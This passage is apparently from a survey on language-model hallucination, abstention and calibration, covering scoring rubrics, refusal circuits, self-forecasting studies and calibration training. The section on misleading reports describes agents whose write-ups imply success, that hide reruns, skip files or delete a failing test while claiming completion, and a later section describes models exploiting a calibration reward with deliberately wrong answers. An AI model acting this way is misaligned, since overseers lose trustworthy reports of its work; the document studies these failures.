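An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than the threshold

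t = L / (1 + L)

For L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer produces the same threshold.

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rules in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as a student does in an exam. Evaluators could add these rubrics to existing benchmarks instead of creating separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore more easily.

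The case study tested four models on SimpleQA with and without a check. For the check, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the model instead chose the better of its two answers. Each cell in the table shows the score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, scored by accuracy | Prompt states no penalty | Prompt states L = 1 |
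|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy with the ordinary prompt, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score under the open rubrics. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the no-penalty version of the check never abstains and so can't lose points by abstaining. Scoring with a penalty also favoured the check when the prompt was ordinary and didn't mention the penalty. With L = 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 in this setting.

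Stating the penalty alone, without the check, raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still weren't cautious enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been instructed to abstain when its chance of being right was below that level.

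### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

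Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. The features came from the base model, so pretraining had produced a signal of familiarity before developers taught the model to decline questions.

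The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

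These boosts were about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at that point, so they don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. Removing the unknown-name direction from the 2B model's weights was a better test because it adds no artificial signal. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on that direction.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains that the model declines to answer unless something suppresses that default, as features for known names can. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer questions about him until the researchers added a signal of familiarity, when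 it started to hallucinate.

The model may have invented the bus time because this mechanism misfired. The model knows the valley railway from years of web pages, and that familiarity may be enough to suppress the refusal, even though none of those pages contains the replacement bus timetable.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Just before a model begins its response, they compare the score of the most likely token that would start an answer with that of the most likely token that would start an abstention:

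Δ = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which makes the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models therefore often answered even though they had information that something was wrong with the question.

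The researchers next searched for the components of each network that influence Δ. They found a small set, typically about 5% of the total, and called it the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the model's tendency to answer.

To test this, they amplified each group by a factor of up to three. When the abstaining parts were amplified, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering parts had the opposite effect. At extreme strengths, amplifying the answering parts almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining parts never came close to eliminating unjustified answers.

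Removing either set of parts made the models answer more often. This was expected for the abstaining parts, whose removal changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the answering parts changed 31.7% of decisions to an answer and only 3.4% to an abstention. It also made Δ much worse at identifying unanswerable questions. The answering parts evidently carry information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards giving one.

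A small classifier that read the circuit's activity was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ. This is further evidence that the networks contain usable information that doesn't reach the response. But the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model invents a birthday that someone could look up.

### Raters and unfamiliar training examples

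Human raters could also teach models to guess. When post-training rewards the answers that raters prefer, a rater who can't check a bus time may choose "9.40" over "I don't know". *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection-research centre HZI, asserts that this training rewards models for sounding confident even where admitting ignorance would be more accurate. But Kalai and colleagues list human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. Both can be true if raters penalise wrong answers when they notice the error but reward them when they don't.

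Tülu 3 fits the scoring explanation better, since its abstention got worse after a training stage that used automatically checked answers and no raters. This is only one model, so raters may still have a larger influence in others.

Fine-tuning may also teach guessing by accident. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include a correct answer about an obscure painter the base model knows nothing about. The model can't recall the fact, so it may learn to give a specific answer even when a name is unfamiliar. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues as finding that unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning increase hallucination. In terms of Ferrando and colleagues' features, such examples could weaken the link between an unknown name and a refusal, though neither team tested that.

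### Would different benchmarks change training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so better scoring rules would lead to more honest models. Their experiment shows that open rubrics would favour one method of reducing errors, but it doesn't test this argument, because the researchers didn't train a model or observe how a company makes decisions.

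Developers care about more than accuracy. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with an ordinary prompt. Judging by its scores, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently accepted lower accuracy on this benchmark to reduce errors.

Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could learn to follow open rubrics perfectly in tests and still guess when someone asks about a bus. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ordinary prompts more realistic. Companies could also put the penalty into the training reward without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

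### Where the explanations differ

All of these explanations fit the observation that models give specific, confident answers when they don't know the answer. Most are compatible with each other, because pretraining could create the tendency to guess and later training could preserve or strengthen it. They differ in where they predict the most errors and in what should reduce those errors.

| Explanation | Where guessing should be most common | What should reduce it |
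|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on arbitrary facts | Rare facts, even before post-training | More coverage of those facts, or training to abstain |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | After training with answer keys | Penalties for wrong answers |
| Rater preference | Claims that raters can't easily check | Raters who verify the facts |
| Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples | After training on facts new to the model | Removing those examples or changing their answers to "I don't know" |
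| False familiarity | Well-known names with an obscure detail missing | A refusal that depends on the detail, not just the name |

The two accounts of what happens inside the network also differ on which tendency comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it, whereas in the ten models Nguyen and colleagues studied, a tendency to answer builds up first and signs of doubt appear late. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, since an unknown name is easier to spot than a missing detail in a long text. Testing both kinds of question on the same model would help settle this.

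False familiarity would also explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' test abstained less often on obscure artworks and papers than on fabricated ones. Right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't predict that difference, because it rewards a guess whenever there is any chance of being right.

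## Predicting and reporting one's own success

An agent that takes on a whole task has more to judge than a model answering one question about a bus time, because the agent's success also depends on tools that may fail and steps it hasn't taken yet. Suppose the couple asks an agent to book their entire trip to the lakes for at most €600. Before it starts, the agent should be able to estimate its chance of success. If the cheap train tickets sell out halfway through, the estimate should fall. If it falls far enough, the agent should ask the couple before it pays for a non-refundable room. If the agent never finds a bus for the last stretch, its final message should tell them so.

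An agent can do some of this well and the rest badly. For example, it might forecast accurately and then ignore the forecast, or discover that there is no bus and leave that out of the message.

### Forecasts before a programming task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models' forecasts of their own success and the decisions that depend on them. In the simplest, they showed Llama, GPT and Claude models the 1,140 Python problems of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They asked each model to state the percentage chance that it would solve each problem in one attempt, without solving it first, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They separately had each model attempt the problems and compared its average forecast with its success rate.

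Every model overestimated its success, but most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they could solve from ones they couldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones, and no better at distinguishing the problems. Claude models improved with general ability, though most were still worse at distinguishing the problems than several Llama and GPT models.

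The researchers had to switch off written reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore don't show how well these models would predict their success with written reasoning on.

### Accepting or declining paid work

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who receives nine offers in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers stayed in the prompt, along with the results of those it had accepted. Half of the contracts were within the model's ability on average, so it would break even by accepting everything or by declining everything. The expected profit per contract is

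½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

which is 50 cents for a model that can tell the two apart perfectly.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It had become more selective, but no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 85% of unsolvable ones, which earns 6.5 cents per contract. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents per contract, even if it ranks the contracts exactly as before.

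The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model remained somewhat overoptimistic. Average forecasts stayed above 50% even though half of the contracts were beyond the models' ability. Acceptance rates fell much further than forecasts because the models were risk-averse. With $1 to win and $1 to lose, the break-even chance of success is 50%, but these models accepted only when their forecasts were higher. If a model accepts only contracts with a forecast of at least 80%, and most of its forecasts are around 85%, lowering them by ten points would make it decline most offers.

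Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' stated chances of success, and that the problem lay in those estimates. The model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, which may have helped make the two consistent. The prompt also told the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, but some models still didn't adjust much.

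### Updating during the work

The third experiment used 499 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually solving the task. According to the prompt, their estimates mattered, not whether they succeeded.

Most models' estimates did not improve as they got to know the task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

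Early in the work, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on those they would fail, which made their forecasts more informative. Later, their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up, and discrimination dropped below its starting level. Several Sonnet models regained some discrimination when asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted.

Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones here, and sometimes did worse, even though this time they could reason in writing. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a parallel study of multi-step tasks, also found systematic overconfidence.

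### Dividing a token budget in advance

A contractor can consider each offer by itself, but an agent with a limited budget has to compare tasks, because tokens it spends on one are no longer available for the others. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, test this with sets of 30 problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming or Humanity's Last Exam. They first run the model once on every problem to record which ones it solves and how many tokens each takes. In the main test, the model then gets half of that total number of tokens. Before it solves anything, it has to write a plan that lists the problems it will attempt, their order and the number of tokens for each. The score is

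efficiency = (V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random)

where V is the number of problems the plan solves, V_random is the average for random plans, and V_oracle is the most that a planner could achieve if it knew the recorded results. If random plans solve 8 problems, the best possible plan 16 and the model's plan 12, the efficiency is 0.5. A negative score is worse than random.

The researchers score each plan with advisory and with binding token limits. Suppose a plan allots 2,000 tokens to a problem that takes 2,500. The model can still finish under advisory limits if enough of the total budget is left. If the limits are binding, the software cuts it off at 2,000 tokens, so it earns no point for the problem but has still used those tokens.

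Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, most of them with written reasoning both on and off. With advisory limits, no model led in all four fields, and some that planned well in one field did no better than random in another. Larger models weren't consistently better. With binding limits, most scores were negative, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning off scored above zero in every field.

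The negative scores overstate how poorly the models did, because they compare models under binding limits with V_random, which comes from random plans under easier, advisory limits. But the drop in scores from advisory to binding limits shows that models are poor at predicting how many tokens they need. In a follow-up, they rarely kept to their own limits even when the prompt told them to.

Written reasoning usually let a model solve more problems without making it better at planning. In roughly half of the comparisons with advisory limits, the plan lost at least as large a share of the achievable points with reasoning as without it. With binding limits, reasoning usually did harm because the longer solutions exceeded their allotted tokens.

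The researchers also replaced some problems with unsolvable ones. When all 30 were unsolvable, the correct plan included none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three-quarters of these problems and Qwen 2.5 32B left out 40%, but Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B left out less than 8%. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta connect this to the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that reasoning training can weaken abstention. Four models are little evidence for that, especially since Qwen 3 differs from Qwen 2.5 in more than reasoning, being a newer generation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which left out the most problems, is also a reasoning model.

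### Games that offer a way out

These plans are better evidence of self-knowledge than a statement such as "I'm fairly sure I can do this", because researchers can score the consequences of a plan or a decision. The statement may only imitate the way people express confidence.

Psychologists who study animals have to infer uncertainty from behaviour. They give an animal a difficult task, such as judging which of two patterns is denser, and let it decline a trial. If it mostly declines the trials it would have failed, its behaviour probably depends on some internal sign of uncertainty.

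Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned this method into two games. (Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own mental states.) In the Delegate Game, the model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it aims to maximize the team's correct answers. The model sees the teammate's record on earlier questions in the prompt, but is never asked for a confidence level. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated those it had got wrong.

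The models chose to answer questions they had earlier got right only slightly more often than chance. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the highest correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, so Ackerman also measured confidence by how evenly a model had spread its token probabilities over the options. With that measure, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

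Models that had a signal of their own confidence didn't always use it well. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, given how good their teammate was. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, but its explanations often contradicted one another, which is another reason to trust scores over self-descriptions.

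In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do that reliably, the model has to predict what it would normally answer. Some answers would change even without this instruction, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt only told the model that its answer had been lost. If, for example, 20% of answers change in that version and 60% in the real game, the model has achieved half of the possible increase, (60 − 20) / (100 − 20). The best models achieved about half.

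A model could also change its answers by guessing, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman could rule out all three on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

These results leave room to doubt that the models know anything about themselves. Someone who has read thousands of exam papers can tell which questions are hard without knowing who will sit the exam. Likewise, a model may decline to answer a question because it is long and full of symbols, without any access to its own state.

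A general sense of problem difficulty would have been enough for the contracts. For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues chose the solvable problems from 271 that every model in the group had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. *TRIAGE* uses each model's own results, but a plan that puts easy-looking problems first would also beat a random one.

Ackerman tried to remove the effect of such cues statistically. He controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for science questions also for human difficulty ratings. For some models he added their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These cues often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and they sometimes misled it. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although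 they did better than average on those. The correlations of up to 0.3 were calculated after applying these controls, but a cue that Ackerman didn't measure could still explain part of them.

A stricter test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model that has seen the same evidence about it. If the first model has privileged access to its own state, its predictions should be better. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a second on the first one's actual behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, but only on simple tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words. They found no sign that a model's answers matched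 its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model.

The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues didn't. Neither experiment covered long tasks. Researchers could test these by having one model forecast another's success on SWE-bench and comparing that forecast with the second model's own.

Someone deciding whether to hand a task to a model only needs its forecast of success to be accurate, whether the forecast comes from privileged access or from a good sense of the task's difficulty. But a forecast based on a sense of difficulty will fail where the model's weaknesses are unusual. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* look easy and are easy for people, so a model that relied on apparent difficulty would be confident about exactly the ones it gets wrong.

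### Misjudged work and misleading reports

After the work is done, the agent can describe what it did instead of predicting what it will do, but its description can still be wrong in two ways. Miscalibration means that the agent's estimate of its success is wrong, even if it reports that estimate faithfully. Misreporting means that the report gives a different picture from the agent's own records. If the agent knew that there was no bus and didn't tell the couple, better calibration would not help them.

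GPT-6 Astra's report in Epoch's pilot experiment looks like a misjudgment, because the agent seems to have mistaken its own token limit for a fact about the models it tested. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes similar failures. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing on two research questions. They completed all the engineering but had a poor sense of what makes research publishable and of the resources they were using. The researchers behind the two projects rejected both papers.

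Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), found clearer cases of misreporting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable's achieved no real improvement, yet the models' write-ups implied success.

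Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem. Fable said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work that the methods drew on. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or merely incoherent. In any case, the write-ups would have misled a reader who trusted them about facts that were in the transcripts.

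Agents also misreport simpler work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared each agent's report with a log of the files it had opened. Agents skipped some files in two-thirds of the runs and didn't tell the user in about four-fifths of those, so more than half of all reports were misleading about how much the agent had read. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Some of these agents may have lost track of what they had read, which would make their claims careless rather than knowingly false.

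Severe cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. One agent was updating a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning but marked the tests as converted in its summary to the user. The 2% doesn't contradict the higher figure, because it covers only severe cases and most sessions probably didn't involve reviewing a large collection of files.

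Newer models don't always report more fully. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on their work. The increase appeared in two tests that involved obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", although an omission alone doesn't prove intent to deceive. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information and left it out, which is a failure of reporting rather than of calibration.

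## Training and system methods that improve confidence and abstention

Extra instructions helped OpenAI's coding agents report obstacles they had already detected. Instructions help much less when a model's confidence is inaccurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prompted a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its expected calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 percentage points, whereas training with a different reward reduced it to 3.

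### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose a model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the answer has probability p of being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p regardless of q, so training never corrects q. Damani and colleagues' model ended up stating 90% to 100% confidence for almost everything.

They therefore subtracted each answer's Brier score as a penalty, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

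R = y − (q − y)²

The expected reward is now p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest at q = p. The table shows this calculation for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| What the model does | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |
| States 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| States 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

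The last row is there because a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that states its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it always earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That depends on the balance between the rewards for correctness and calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Doubling the calibration penalty also causes a problem. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports it honestly, then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

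Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this with Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model. On questions about a set of paragraphs, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some responses were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That is a reasonable way to abstain on a hard question, but on one set of mathematics problems the model abstained on every problem, although right-or-wrong training had reached 39% to 53% accuracy. On another set the doubled penalty made almost no difference, so the loophole may not appear in a short test.

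Their proofs also connect this reward to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a rubric's confidence threshold is drawn at random, with low thresholds more likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, the expected reward is the same as with the single Brier penalty.

### What calibration rewards cost

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They often removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't answer some questions reliably. Accuracy was 62.1% with the Brier penalty and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward alone. The penalty raised AUROC, which here measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69.

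Part of the gain carried over to six other datasets. The average calibration error there was 40 points before any reinforcement learning, 46 after right-or-wrong training and 21 with the Brier penalty. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the penalty, at 56.2% against 53.9% for right-or-wrong training. An error of 21 points is still large, and calibration varied between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because it states high confidence everywhere and got about 90% of those questions right.

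The method also makes answers longer. On HotpotQA the model wrote an average of 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the right-or-wrong model, mostly because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained other models on mathematics with the same reward. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1% on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, from 56.9% to 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and by less than a point on Qwen3-8B. Calibration improved on all three, including on questions outside mathematics. Lee and Lee proposed their own variant, which also asks the model how sure it is of its reasoning and penalises high confidence in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. This variant recovered more than half of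 the accuracy lost on Llama.

In one experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written analyses of doubt and then trained it on mathematics. Its accuracy in other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors.

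None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The argument for the reward doesn't depend on model size, but a stronger model might be better at exploiting a badly balanced reward.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Abstention fine-tuning teaches a model to decline to answer instead of stating its confidence as a percentage. In R-Tuning, an early version from 2024, researchers ask the model every question in a training set. They keep the correct answer as the training target if the model gets it right, and replace it with "I don't know" if it doesn't. They then fine-tune the model on these targets.

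With this method, luck determines the targets for borderline questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, about 50 will get the correct answer as their target and about 50 will get "I don't know". Nothing in the questions explains the difference, so the model learns an inconsistent rule. A stricter version asks each question ten times and keeps only those the model always gets right or always gets wrong. This requires ten times as many answers and discards many questions the model knows fairly well. A question the model answers correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being kept.

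An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's internal activity to find the clear cases:

1. They ask the model 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and record which it gets right.
2. They train a probe to separate the two groups by the model's internal activity at the end of the question. The probe draws a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, where x is the activity.
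3. For each remaining training question they compute the distance from that boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and keep only the quarter that lies farthest away.
4. They fine-tune the model to answer the questions on one side and to say "I don't know" to those on the other.

A combined score, where 100 is best, measures how well the model still answers questions it originally got right and declines those it got wrong. On TriviaQA, the method raised this score from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama3-8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. Discarding the borderline questions helped most consistently. When the researchers used the probe's labels but kept all the questions, Llama reached 75.7 and Qwen dropped to 73.3.

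The gain over R-Tuning depended on the model. On three datasets not used in training, Llama gained about five points on each, while Qwen gained 2.9 points on one and less than a point on the other two.

The model still refuses some questions it could answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama scored 54.0 for answering what it knew after this fine-tuning, compared with 47.0 after R-Tuning and 61.4 when the prompt told it to abstain if unsure. The prompted model was much worse at declining, however, scoring 56.3 against 78.4 for the new method. Because borderline questions are removed from the training data, the model also isn't trained to handle them, though they will still come up in ordinary use.

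### Rewarding abstention case by case

Fine-tuning fixes the labels before training begins, although training changes what the model can answer. Reinforcement learning can update them as it goes, since it samples several answers to each question anyway. TruthRL, an earlier method, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, make two changes. They subtract half of a Brier penalty from the reward for answering, with the average token probability as the confidence. They also let the reward for abstaining depend on how the model's other answers to the same question turned out:

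abstention reward = 0.5 × (2Q − 1)

Q is the probability, estimated from those answers, that the model would be right less than half of the time. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, one right answer out of four gives a Q of 81% and a reward of 0.31 for abstaining. Three right answers give a Q of 19% and a reward of −0.31 for abstaining. Ignoring the Brier penalty, answering has an expected reward of about −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. TruthRL, which gives abstaining a fixed reward of zero, favours the same choices, but the adaptive reward widens the gap between the better choice and the worse one.

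Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, giving the models five Wikipedia passages with each question. The table shows the percentages of all questions that Llama answered correctly and incorrectly, calculated from the published scores. Llama abstained on the rest.

| Dataset | Right-or-wrong reward (correct / incorrect) | TruthRL (correct / incorrect) | CalibraRL (correct / incorrect) |
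|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.5 / 50.5 | 33.7 / 19.4 | 26.5 / 12.1 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 / 26.5 | 68.3 / 18.9 | 60.9 / 15.0 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 / 61.4 | 24.5 / 22.7 | 20.7 / 15.5 |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward on Natural Questions, CalibraRL avoids 38 wrong answers per hundred questions and loses 23 right ones. On TriviaQA, where the model was already right most of the time, it avoids 11.5 and loses 12.6, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Compared with TruthRL on TriviaQA, CalibraRL is worthwhile only if the harm is almost twice the good. The results for Qwen are more clearly favourable, because CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. With Llama on TriviaQA, CalibraRL also beat R-Tuning on both counts. R-Tuning answered 49.9% of questions correctly and 15.9%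 incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues report that calibration error on the answered questions fell by 30.8% on average. Much of this drop probably comes from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose by about 26 points compared with the untrained model, but its calibration error fell by only 12.5 points, from 31.8 to 19.3. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen.

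The behaviour carries over unevenly to new questions. A Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave 9.7 points more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, compared with 14.4 points for a model trained on Natural Questions itself. On HotpotQA, the TriviaQA-trained model gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Developers can also leave the model alone and filter its answers. Conformal abstention uses questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measure confidence by how many sampled answers agree, and have the model itself judge whether two answers match. Given n test questions and a limit α, they choose the lowest threshold for which

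(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a travel company has 99 questions with known answers, samples ten answers to each and wants to answer at most 5% of all questions incorrectly.

| Samples that must agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 99 | 30 | 31% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 57 | 7 | 8% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 48 | 4 | 5% |
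| All 10 | 35 | 1 | 2% |

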